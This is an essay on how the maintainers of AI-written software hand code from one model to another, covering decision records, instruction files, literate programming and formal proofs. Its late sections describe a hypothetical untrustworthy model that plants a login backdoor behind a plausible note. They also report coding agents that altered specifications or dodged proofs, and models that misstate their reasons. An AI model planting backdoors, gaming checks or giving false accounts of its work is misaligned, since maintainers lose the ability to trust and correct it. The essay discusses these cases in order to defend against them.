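Characterization tests cover only the inputs the maintainer thought of. Once there is a new version, running it and the old one on the same real inputs can catch more. Suppose somebody rewrites `order_price` so that it rounds the discounted price to the nearest cent. All the tests above still pass, because none of those prices involves a fraction of a cent. The maintainer then runs last year's orders through both versions. One order was for 101 units at 201 cents each, or 20,301 cents before the discount. Ninety percent of that is 18,270.9, so the old function returns 18,270 and the new one returns 18,271. A customer's accounting software may reject an invoice that is off by one cent.

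The comparison can continue on live orders. The program calls both functions, charges the price the old one returns and logs any difference. This is safe for a function that only calculates. If the function also charged a credit card, running both versions would charge the customer twice, so the maintainer would have to separate the calculation from the payment first.

Sometimes the sensible choice is for the maintainer to leave the old function unchanged and put a new function, or wrapper, around it. All other code calls the wrapper, and new features go there. If the company wants to take 5% off every order in August, the wrapper can reduce the price the old function returns. But this also takes 5% off the crate deposit, because the old function returns a single total and the wrapper can't separate the deposit from it. Wrapping works best when the new feature needs only the inputs and the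 final result.

Freezing a part of the code also works only for a while, because the programming language, outside libraries and tax rules it depends on all change. When a security hole turns up in a frozen part, someone has to change the code. A team should therefore record which parts it has frozen and which outside components they rely on.

Replacing the code piece by piece is slower, but it can eventually remove the old code. The wrapper routes each order to either the old function or the new one. At first, it sends only orders under 100 units to the new function, which only has to multiply two numbers. After the comparison has shown no differences for a few weeks, the wrapper also sends it larger orders from customers outside the K group. If something goes wrong, the maintainer changes the wrapper back. The K orders move last, after the sales department has answered the question about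 two crates. Orders of 144 units might stay with the old function until the last K contract ends. The company can then delete that function without anyone having rewritten the strange line.

### Throwing the code away and regenerating it

All this takes a person's time, while a model can write a new pricing function in seconds. Carlini's whole compiler cost less than $20,000. At those prices, understanding an old program might cost a company more than replacing it, and the replacement would start without years of accumulated patches. Naur also recommended starting over when a human team had lost the theory of a program. There is some evidence for this approach in the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, where Opus did better when it discarded Haiku's half-finished edits and started again.

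Opus was the stronger model in that experiment. When a builder becomes unavailable, its successor is often weaker and may be unable to rebuild the program. In the *AgentBaton* experiments, the small model Qwen solved far more tasks when it took over Kimi K3's work almost halfway through than when it started from nothing. A weak successor that discards the files loses most of that advantage. Even the strong models in SlopCodeBench struggled to build a program through a long series of requests.

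A new version also needs a complete description of what the old one did, which the company usually lacks. A request for a function that "gives 10% off from 100 units" will produce clean code that never charges the crate deposit. Users may also depend on behavior that no document mentions. The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* applies Hyrum's law here, a rule of thumb that once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviors, including its speed and the order in which it lists results. The post adds that old code, even if an AI wrote it, has been through review, testing and real use, and that a regenerated version has to go through all of that again before it can be trusted as much. The post offers no measurements, but the one-cent difference in the pricing example is a small case of the same problem.

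Regeneration is much safer while the old program is still running. A model writes a new version, the maintainer compares the two on real inputs, and the old version stays in use until the differences are gone or somebody has approved them. This is in effect piece-by-piece replacement, with a model writing the code. The comparison can still miss rare cases. If no K customer ordered 144 units last year, it won't reveal that the deposit is missing.

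Nobody knows when replacing an AI-built codebase becomes cheaper than maintaining it, and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found no dataset that shows this. A maintainer can try regenerating a single function such as `order_price`, because comparing the two versions takes minutes and the old one is still there if the new one fails. With a program the size of Carlini's compiler, a weaker successor model could spend weeks on a replacement before it becomes clear that it can't finish.

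## Recording the reasons: decision records and literate programming

The crate deposit in the pricing function made sense only to someone who had found the linked issue. A builder can spare its successor that search by writing down the reason when it makes the decision. Take another invented function, which sends a company's invoices to the tax office every night and returns the ones the tax office rejected:

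```python
def send_invoices(invoices, tax_office):
    rejected = []
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not tax_office.send([invoice]):
            rejected.append(invoice)
    return rejected
```

The `send` function takes a list, so a maintainer can see that one request could carry many invoices, which would be much faster. A model asked to speed up the job would probably try that first. But suppose the tax office rejects the whole list if one invoice in it is invalid. The code doesn't show this rule, or that the builder tried longer lists and gave up, or how many invoices a night would make the current method too slow. Tests may not help either if they replace the tax office with a stand-in that accepts everything.

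Software engineers call this missing information the design rationale. It consists of the reasons for a choice, including the rejected alternatives and the constraints that ruled them out.

### The form of a decision record

In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the programmer Michael Nygard proposed that teams keep a short, numbered text file for each important design decision, in the same repository as the code. Each decision record has a title and four parts: the context, which describes the facts and pressures in neutral terms; the decision, which states what the team will do; the status, which shows whether the decision still holds; and the consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as replaced. Nygard wanted to help newcomers who find a puzzling decision and, without knowing the reasons for it, can only accept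 or change it blindly.

Nygard's template has no separate section for rejected alternatives. A later template, Markdown Architectural Decision Records, adds an analysis of the options and comes in full and minimal versions, according to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). The example below has Nygard's four parts, plus one for the alternatives and one for the conditions under which the team should reconsider the decision.

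```
14. Send invoices to the tax office one at a time

Status: Accepted, 3 March 2026

Context

We send about 2,000 invoices a night, between 1:00 and 3:00. About five are invalid. The tax office accepts up to 100 invoices per request, but it rejects the whole request if any invoice is invalid, and does not tell us which one. It allows us one connection at a time and suspends our account after 20 rejections in a night. A request takes about half a second.

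Decision
We will send each invoice in its own request.

We rejected two alternatives. With batches of 100, one invalid invoice would hold up 99 valid ones. We also considered halving the batch after each rejection until we found the invalid invoice, but this takes up to 8 rejections per invalid invoice, so five invalid invoices could cause 40.

Consequences

The job takes about 17 minutes a night. It will exceed its two hours if we have more than 14,400 invoices.

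Revisit when
- we have more than 10,000 invoices a night, or
- the tax office starts to tell us which invoice was invalid.
```

A maintainer who wants to send batches can now see the problem in a minute. One who thinks of the cleverer method of halving the batches can see that the builder considered it too, and can check the arithmetic. The last part of the record keeps maintainers from following the decision after the reason for it is gone. If the tax office improves its service, they can switch to batches without wondering what else might break.

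Few projects record decisions this thoroughly. About half of the repositories that use decision records contain only one to five, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026). A choice as small as the invoice loop would usually go unrecorded.

### Why a record can be tidier than the work

The builder probably didn't reach its decision in the order that record 14 presents. It may have started with batches of 100, lost a night's invoices, tried halving the batches and got the account suspended. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that designers should still write their documents as if they had known everything from the start. They accepted that no real project runs that way, because clients don't know exactly what they want, many facts emerge only during the work, and people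 make mistakes. But readers want to understand the program, and the story of its discovery makes that harder. Parnas and Clements compared this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually much neater than the first one its author found.

They kept one part of the real history in their documents, the alternatives they had rejected and why, because they expected maintainers to ask the same questions years later.

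An agent's trajectory records the whole process of discovery, and the document Parnas and Clements wanted is a much shorter text written from it. In the handover experiments, even a brief account of earlier work saved a successor effort, but only on interrupted tasks. Parnas and Clements's advice lets designers fake only the order of events. If the tax office never set a limit of 20 rejections, record 14 gives a false reason, and its tidiness only makes that reason more convincing. Models easily write tidy explanations, whether or not the facts are right.

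### Capturing reasons before coding and at each commit

Some reasons exist before anyone writes code, and teams often leave them in meetings and chats. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a tool that collects them. It starts from a client's informal brief and takes an engineer through the decision records field by field, challenging assumptions. The engineer makes or confirms each decision. From the approved records, Sdlicit drafts requirements and test scenarios in a structured form of plain English. For the invoice job, a scenario might read "Given one invalid invoice among three, when the job runs, then the tax office accepts the other two." Software can run these scenarios as tests once somebody has connected them to the program. The documents stay in the project folder, where developers and coding agents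 can consult them later.

Krijgsman and colleagues tested Sdlicit on a brief for a time-tracking application. It produced documents with an average of 85.6 links between them, compared with 15.8 for a conventional workflow. Sdlicit creates these links automatically as it writes, so the higher count shows only that the tool works as designed. Nobody maintained a program in the study, so it doesn't show whether the links help with maintenance. The method also can't capture what a builder learns only by trying, such as how the tax office treats a bad batch.

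Lore, a proposal by Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, records reasons later, at each commit. Git, the version control system most projects use, allows labeled lines called trailers at the end of a commit message. Lore defines a set of labels for them. For the invoice function, the message might be:

```
Stop one invalid invoice from holding up the rest

Constraint: Tax office rejects a whole request for one bad invoice
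Rejected: Batches of 100 | one bad invoice holds up 99 valid ones
Rejected: Halve rejected batches | risks over 20 rejections a night
Confidence: high
Directive: Do not batch without checking the tax office's rules
Tested: One invalid invoice among three
Not-tested: More than 10,000 invoices in a night
```

Three more labels record how widely the change could cause damage, how easily someone could reverse it, and which other commits are related. Before editing a file, an agent runs a command that collects the constraints, rejected alternatives and directives from the file's history. Stetsenko argues for using commits because they need no extra setup and suit decisions like the invoice loop, which are too small for most teams' decision records. The builder also has the reasons at hand when it commits, so writing them down takes little work.

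A commit message stays attached to the exact change it describes, so later edits can't make it wrong about that change. But the constraints it records may later stop applying, and Lore has a command for finding those that may have expired. The messages also disappear if somebody copies the files into a new repository without their history, which is easy to do in a hurried handover.

Lore is only a proposal so far. Stetsenko suggests giving two teams the same project for six months, one using Lore and the other ordinary commit messages, and counting how often agents propose approaches that somebody has already rejected. This would also be a good test of handovers, especially if a weaker model took over in the fourth month.

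### Instruction files and whether they help

Instruction files are by far the most common agent-era method. A developer puts a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the repository, and the coding agent loads it at the start of every session. Typical files contain build and test commands, a map of the program's folders, and rules such as "never import from the server folder in the client folder." *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular repositories in which 26.3% had agent instructions and 74% of the individual instructions gave no reason. Without the reason, a successor that reads "send invoices one at a time" can't tell when the rule has stopped making sense.

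Unlike the other methods, instruction files have been tested in controlled experiments, with disappointing results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar projects whose developers had written such files. Files generated by the agents' own models lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

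The files did make the work more expensive. The table gives the average cost per task on the less familiar projects.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Costs rise by an average of 23% with generated files and 19% with the developers' own. The paper gives 19% as the maximum for developers' files, but its cost figures show a rise of about 42% for GPT-5.2. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. They used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase, which most of the files contained, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

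In an experiment that resembles a handover, Gloaguen and colleagues had the two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, write instruction files for the two weaker ones. The weaker models' performance rose by 2% on the well-known projects and fell by 3% on the others, compared with using files they had written themselves. A strong model's description of a codebase is therefore not automatically useful to a weaker model. But the stronger models had not built the code, so they could describe only what they found in the projects' files and had no rejected alternatives to pass on.

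*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 percentage points. An analysis of near misses suggests that the agents failed because of faulty engineering, not because they lacked a fact the file could have supplied. One project's file did contain a useful warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning always in view, Claude ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks from that project.

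Other studies are more favorable. Ghimire and Damian mention one in which instruction files reduced running time and output, and another in which prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code" helped most. They also cite *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), based on 93 trials, as evidence that structured descriptions of a program's architecture help weaker models most. This finding fits the needs of a weak successor better than Gloaguen and colleagues' results, and it deserves a larger test.

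Both controlled tests scored agents by whether hidden tests passed. Yu and colleagues found that passing tests is almost unrelated to respecting a project's design constraints, which are what a good instruction file would contain. An agent that batches the invoices would pass a test whose stand-in for the tax office accepts batches, with or without the file. The experiments give good grounds for leaving out overviews and anything else an agent can find in the code, but they can't show whether recording hidden constraints in a file prevents later mistakes. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend keeping only instructions that the repository doesn't already contain.

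### Literate programming

All these methods keep the reasons beside the code. Donald Knuth's *Literate Programming* (1984) proposed putting them in the same text, written mainly for a human reader. The author explains the program in whatever order makes it easiest to understand and places named pieces of code in the explanation. Here is the invoice function in the notation of noweb, a later and simpler tool than Knuth's:

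```
The tax office rejects a whole request if one invoice in it is
invalid, so each invoice gets a request of its own.

<<send one invoice>>=
if not tax_office.send([invoice]):
    rejected.append(invoice)
@

The nightly job does this for every invoice and returns the
failures, which the accounts department corrects the next morning.

<<nightly job>>=
def send_invoices(invoices, tax_office):
    rejected = []
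    for invoice in invoices:
        <<send one invoice>>
    return rejected
@
```

Two programs, which Knuth called TANGLE and WEAVE, process this source. TANGLE replaces `<<send one invoice>>` with the two lines it names and removes the prose, leaving the runnable function from the start of this section. WEAVE produces a typeset document with the explanation, the code and an index. The piece about a single invoice can come first because it contains the surprising decision, even though its code runs in the middle of the loop.

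In 1986, Jon Bentley used his magazine column "Programming Pearls" to have Knuth demonstrate the method on a small task, printing the most common words in a text with their counts. Knuth wrote a literate program of several pages around a specially designed data structure, and Douglas McIlroy reviewed it. McIlroy admired the explanation but not the program. He solved the same problem by joining six short commands that used standard Unix tools to split, sort and count the words. He thought Knuth had shown how to program intelligibly but not wisely, because he had built from scratch what others had already built and tested.

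The comparison was a little unfair, since Bentley had asked for a demonstration of literate programming. Still, the criticism matters for handovers, because a strong model could write an elegant custom program with an excellent explanation, and its successor would have to maintain all of it. Six standard commands need much less explanation, and other people maintain them.

Literate programming never became common practice, partly because writing and updating the prose takes so much time. Language models have cut much of that time, and two recent projects revive the idea. *Renaissance of Literate Programming in the Era of LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether literate documents help models write code by asking for 12 small functions in Scheme, which models know less well than Python. GPT-4o got all 12 right when it had both the language standard and the literate documents,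 and nine with the standard alone. The older GPT-4 got 11 right with the documents.

However, the documents also gave instructions for writing the code. For a function that returns the last items of a list, the sample document gives the starting case, the step to repeat and a helper function, which is most of the solution. Zhang and colleagues also report that their documents made small models' Python code about as reliable as that of large ones, but their main example is the same list function, and they describe the improvement in words rather than numbers. The experiment shows that detailed instructions help a model write a short function, but it did not test whether they help anyone change an existing program.

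*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* introduces Notlob, a language that puts prose, code and checks in one file. In a small Fibonacci example, the opening sentence explains that each number is the sum of the two before it. Further down, a few lines of code state the same rule as a property, which the computer tests on many inputs. Notlob also maps every heading, function and test, and the references between them, so that an agent can jump from a piece of code to the text that discusses it. The paper advises authors to use the prose to explain motives and constraints instead of describing the code again. It reports experience from a few projects but leaves experimental evaluation to future work. In those projects, coding agents sometimes searched for a word and read only the few lines around it, so they missed the explanation above.

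### When the explanation and the code drift apart

Even when the text sits next to the code, a developer can update one without the other. Suppose the tax office starts naming invalid invoices, and a developer in a hurry switches the function to batches but leaves record 14 unchanged. A year later, a weaker model reads the record, sees that the code violates it and changes the function back, so the outdated record has done more harm than having none.

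Ghimire and Damian measured this kind of drift in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects by looking at statements that a program can check. They first checked paths, which tell the agent where a file or folder is. An estimated 2.2% were wrong, about the same share as in the README files written for people. Of the 44,732 paths that were right when written, 2.6% went out of date within the study period, and developers or agents corrected 61% of those. Most corrections came in the same commit as the code change. Paths that weren't corrected in that commit tended to stay wrong, and those still wrong at the end of the study had typically been so for 59 days.

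These figures are encouraging, but the study followed each path for a median of only 1.7 months. About 1% of correct paths went out of date per month. At that rate, roughly 11% would be out of date after a year if none were corrected, although the true figure may be lower because most of the losses came soon after writing. Paths are also the easiest kind of statement to keep right, since an agent that looks for a missing folder notices the error at once, whereas no similar error alerts it when the reason for a decision no longer applies.

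The second kind of statement did much worse. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. One project's rule banned a standard data-format library from its business code, which used that library in 107 places. For most of the broken rules, the offending code was older than the instruction file, so the file apparently described the program its developers wanted. An agent that reads the library rule can't tell whether the 107 uses are mistakes, exceptions or code that nobody has replaced yet. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

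Even a record that can't drift may have been incomplete from the start. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, compared 277 sets of commit messages with the changes they described. The changes were to "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for agents, which developers had copied and adapted. Labels based on the messages alone captured an average of 63.4% of the kinds of change identified from the edits. Conversely, 59.8% of the kinds of change identified from the messages had no match in the edits. Some of these mismatches may come from vague messages that the labelers had to interpret, so the figure doesn't mean that most of the messages were false.

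The messages were weakest on reasons. About 76% gave a goal, such as supporting another platform, but only 22% mentioned a requirement that made the change necessary, and 9% gave no reason at all. Sun and colleagues found the same preference for goals in the commits of ordinary Java projects. Lore's separate labels for constraints and rejected alternatives might prompt a builder to fill this gap, but might also prompt it to make something up.

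### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A model's explanation of its own choice can be wrong even if the model wrote it immediately, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favor A, and they justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

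Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Those models are old, and neither study looked at design decisions, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would misstate its reasons for a piece of code.

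A false account of the builder's motive often does no harm to maintenance. The builder may have sent invoices one by one only because that was the simplest loop to write, and cited the tax office's policy afterwards. If the policy is real, the successor should keep the loop anyway. This is why Parnas and Clements could recommend recording an invented order of events. A false fact is worse, because if the builder made up the limit of 20 rejections, its successors may avoid a good design for years.

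The danger is greatest if a laboratory withdrew the builder because it was untrustworthy. Such a model might have left a deliberate weakness in the code, with a plausible reason for keeping it. For example, a login system might have a branch that accepts an outdated type of password, with a note saying that old machines in the warehouse depend on it and nobody should remove it. A careful successor would leave the branch alone. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents tend to follow written instructions, so a withdrawn model's instruction files and directives could keep influencing its successors. Stetsenko concedes that Lore doesn't solve the problem of trust. Its structured format only makes the notes easier to audit.

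After such a withdrawal, maintainers should stop their agents from loading the builder's instruction files automatically until a person has reviewed them. They can then treat the builder's reasons as claims to investigate. *Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) recommends a similar attitude to any intention inferred from AI-generated code. In its example, an online service calls an expensive outside system before it checks whether the user has paid. The order of the calls is visible in the code, but the idea that only paying users should have access is a guess about what the creator wanted until the creator or an official policy confirms it.

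In the login case, someone can ask the warehouse about its old machines. For a rejected alternative, a maintainer can often repeat the experiment. If the trajectory still exists, the logged output of the original attempt is better evidence than the model's account of it. If a reason can't be confirmed, the maintainer should investigate the code as if no reason had been recorded. That is a lot of work for a large program, so it makes sense to start with code that handles passwords or payments or connects to the outside world.

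### Linking each reason to a check

The best protection against both drift and false reasons is to connect each reason to something a computer can run. The reason in record 14 needs a stand-in for the tax office that is as strict as the real one:

```python
class StrictTaxOffice:
    def __init__(self, invalid):
        self.invalid = invalid
        self.accepted = []

    def send(self, batch):
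        if any(invoice in self.invalid for invoice in batch):
            return False
        self.accepted.extend(batch)
        return True

def test_invalid_invoice_holds_up_no_others():
    # See decision record 14.
    office = StrictTaxOffice(invalid={"B"})
    assert send_invoices(["A", "B", "C"], office) == ["B"]
    assert office.accepted == ["A", "C"]
```

The test passes with the current function. If a successor sends all three invoices in one batch, the tax office accepts none of them, the test fails, and the comment points to the record. The record should also name the test, so that anyone who changes the decision knows which test to change. The test checks only the result, so a successor who finds a safe way to use batches can use it. However, it doesn't count rejections, so halving the batches would pass, and the limit of 20 needs its own test.

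*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that produces such checks from instruction files. The tool extracts each instruction, writes a Python check for it and runs the checks while the agent works. Some checks inspect the source code or the connections between its parts, and others intercept the agent's commands. A language model handles the instructions that need judgment. When someone edits an instruction file, the tool regenerates only the affected checks.

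It is best to run a new check on the day someone writes the rule. In the projects that Ghimire and Damian studied, this would have exposed the 33 rules that the code already broke. A team can still enforce such a rule for new code. If the code uses a banned library in 107 places, the check can fail at 108, and the team can lower the limit as it removes the old uses.

Agents may not add these links unless somebody asks. One of the Notlob projects was a game based on Petri nets, a type of diagram with strict mathematical rules. The prose stated those rules, and the game depended on them, but the agent had written no property tests for them. In separate sessions, agents acting as critics found places where the prose and code disagreed, and proposed turning principles from the text into testable properties. Before a handover, a builder could likewise search its own explanations for statements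 that a test could show to be false.

Tests alone can't keep facts about the outside world up to date. `StrictTaxOffice` behaves as the tax office did in March 2026, and will keep doing so after the real one changes. If the tax office offers a trial system, a scheduled job can send it a batch with one invalid invoice every month and report any change in the response. The nightly job can also warn the team when it passes 10,000 invoices, which covers the other condition in the record. If a fact can't be checked automatically, as with a clause in a contract, the record can at least name the person who confirmed it and give a date for asking again.

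## Formal specifications as limits on later changes

The test with the strict tax office checks only one list of three invoices, so a successor could rewrite the job in a way that handles those three correctly but loses an invoice when the list has fifty. A formal specification states what a program must do for every input it accepts, precisely enough for a computer to check the code against it. If the specification covers what the users need, a successor can rewrite the code without knowing everything the builder knew, because the computer will reject any version that breaks a stated rule.

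### From single tests to proofs

Suppose a bank's program has a function that moves money from a payer's account to a payee's. An ordinary test might start with balances of €100 and €50, transfer €30 and expect €70 and €80. If a successor reorganizes the function and breaks this case, the test will fail, but it doesn't check what happens when a payer with €60 tries to send €100.

A property-based test checks a rule instead of an expected answer, for example that the two balances have the same total before and after a transfer. A tool generates hundreds of random transfers and looks for one that breaks the rule. The test remains useful even if the successor replaces the whole method of calculation. Random inputs can miss rare cases, though, such as the crate deposit on orders of exactly 144 units.

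A contract attaches such rules to the function itself. Its preconditions state what must be true when other code calls the function, such as that the payer has enough money. Its postconditions state what must be true when the function finishes. A contract can also include invariants, conditions that hold before and after every operation, such as that no account has a negative balance. Anyone who changes the function has to keep the postconditions, and anyone who changes a caller has to meet the preconditions, but neither has to read the other's code. This helps a successor that can't take in the whole program. Many languages can check contracts while the program runs, so a faulty transfer stops with an error instead of corrupting a balance, though the bank then finds out about the mistake when a customer's payment fails.

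With a full proof, the bank finds out before the program runs whether the code satisfies its contract. The computer checks this for every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test. The successor can then change anything inside the function as long as the proof still succeeds.

### A transfer the computer can check

Dafny is a programming language with contracts and a built-in verifier. Here is the transfer in Dafny, with all amounts in cents:

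```dafny
method Transfer(payer: int, payee: int, amount: int)
  returns (newPayer: int, newPayee: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= payer
  requires 0 <= payee
  ensures newPayer + newPayee == payer + payee
  ensures newPayer >= 0 && newPayee >= 0
{
  newPayer := payer - amount;
  newPayee := payee + amount;
}
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions and the `ensures` lines are postconditions. Dafny turns the code and the contract into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3 (*ATLAS*, 2025). The solver has to show that (payer − amount) + (payee + amount) equals payer + payee, which holds because the amounts cancel, and that neither new balance is negative. The payer's new balance can't be negative because the amount is at most what the payer had, and the payee's can't be because it is the sum of two numbers that are at least zero. Harder programs need extra hints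 for the solver, but these hints have no effect when the program runs. Amazon's cloud division used Dafny to rewrite and verify the program that checks access permissions, which runs a billion times per second.

Now suppose a successor adds a fee of 25 cents:

```dafny
  newPayer := payer - amount - 25;
```

Dafny rejects this edit because the total falls by 25 cents and a payer who sends their whole balance ends up 25 cents below zero. With only the ordinary test, the successor could change the expected result to include the fee, and the test would pass. The bank can still charge the fee if the successor adds a third balance to receive it and writes a new contract that covers all three balances.

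Another successor wants to limit transfers to €1,000 and writes:

```dafny
  if amount > 100000 {
    newPayer, newPayee := payer, payee;
  } else {
    newPayer, newPayee := payer - amount, payee + amount;
  }
```

Dafny accepts this edit because doing nothing above the limit preserves the total and leaves no balance negative. A customer who sends €1,200 in rent sees no error, and the landlord gets nothing. The contract doesn't require the money to arrive. Dafny would reject the edit if the contract also included the line `ensures newPayee == payee + amount`.

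Even the stronger contract covers only this function. Suppose a customer with €100 transfers €30 to their own account. The function returns €70 and €130, as it should for two accounts with €100 each. If the caller then saves both results to the same account, €70 first and then €130, the customer ends up with €130. To prevent this, the caller needs a separate rule that the two accounts must be different. Anjana Rajan describes the general problem in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026, where she writes that each component can behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

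A contract also gives no protection if the successor can delete it. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes a small logic solver for which he supplied the specifications and coding agents wrote the code and proofs. The agents sometimes changed his specification or assumed an intermediate result they were supposed to prove. Once, an agent copied the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganized version was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements separate from the proofs so that changes to the statements stand out. A team can also put these statements in files that its agents are not permitted to edit.

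### What verified code costs to maintain

The best long-term record of maintaining verified code comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and 20.5 to prove correct. About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into tools that other projects could reuse.

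The team has to redo the affected proofs whenever the kernel or its specification changes. The table gives some of the team's figures.

| Change | Effort to verify |
|---|---|
| Small local optimization that took about a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| Faster route for messages between programs | about 5 months |
| Removing choices that the specification had left open, for a security proof | about 18.5 months, including the new specification |

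The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much work it will take to verify. Early in the seL4 project, the team added a new type of short-lived access right. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on. On the seL4 mailing list, a developer called predicting the cost of such work "a bit of a black art" and said that anyone who wants a new verified feature outside the team's plans has to bring funding for it.

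The proofs also save work. The same developer noted that implementation bugs, a common reason for changing other software, no longer force changes to the verified code. In one case, the invariants in the proof showed that most of a planned optimization was unnecessary, which cut a patch of about 20 lines to one. Without the proof, a successor could not have safely made that cut.

The seL4 proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million by 2021, according to Klein and Kolanski (2021) in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*. By then, the kernel ran on more types of processor and the team had proved more about it. They made the proofs less sensitive to change by hiding details behind general rules and automating routine steps. Software also rechecks the proofs after each change and records which version of the proofs matches each version of the code. A handover should include that record,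 because a proof about an older version of the code may not hold for the current one.

### Repairing a broken proof

A failed proof can mean that the new code is wrong or that the specification is out of date, but sometimes the proof only refers to something that has moved. Here is a function in the proof assistant Lean that returns the last digit of a number, with a proof that the result is below 10:

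```lean
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

theorem lastDigit_small (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit
  omega
```

The `unfold` step replaces the function's name with its definition, so Lean has to prove that the remainder after dividing by 10 is below 10. The `omega` step does this automatically. Now a successor moves the calculation into a helper function:

```lean
def digitHelper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
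def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := digitHelper n
```

The program does what it did before, but the proof fails. After `unfold`, Lean has to prove that `digitHelper n` is below 10, and `omega` doesn't unfold the helper. Writing `unfold lastDigit digitHelper` fixes the proof.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They made small changes to short Lean programs, had Lean confirm that the behavior stayed the same, and rechecked the old proofs. After changes that moved code into a helper, only 4.3% of the human-written reference proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs written by three specialized models. But adding the helper's name to an existing proof step repaired 109 of the 139 failures they tried it on. A weak successor could probably make most of these repairs, and a simple script could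 make many.

Other repairs need a new idea. A garbage collector frees memory that a running program no longer needs. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector whose original proof didn't cover programs that modify existing objects. Modifying an object can make an older object point to a younger one, which breaks an invariant the original proof depended on. Renaming can't fix this, because the invariant is no longer true. Somebody has to find a new one that is true and strong enough to support the proof. OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proofs under close human supervision.

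Researchers built proof repair tools well before coding agents existed. Mandiga and Li mention PUMPKIN PATCH, which learns a repair from one change and applies it to related ones, and Baldur, which gives a language model the failed proof and its error message and asks for a new proof. Agents can now repair proofs with less preparation. Spiwack found them effective at updating all the proofs affected by a small code change, a job he calls time-consuming and often painful for people. But a cheaper model gave "disastrous" results, and with the better one he often used up a week's allowance in under two days. He guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the program.

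### Weaker and stronger models as provers

Spiwack's experience with the cheaper model points to a risk in handovers, since a successor that can't repair proofs may remove them instead. But benchmarks suggest that the gap between weak and strong models depends on the language and is shrinking quickly.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both the code and the proof. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between them. The table shows the share of tasks solved by each of three models, and the share solved by at least one of the nine. Verus is a verifier for the language Rust.

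| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 66.1% | 66.9% | 36.2% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 16.5% | 6.1% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 26.8% |

GPT-5 mini did as well as GPT-5 in Dafny but solved only a third as many tasks in Lean. The tasks were not identical across languages, but a likely reason is that Dafny's solver fills in most proof steps, which leaves less for the model to do. This suggests that a builder who expects a weak model to take over the work should choose a language like Dafny.

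However, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, warns in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that proofs found by such solvers often break when the solver is updated or someone rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. He has an obvious interest in the comparison. Mandiga and Li showed that Lean proofs break easily too. A team that uses Dafny should at least keep a copy of the exact solver version with the code.

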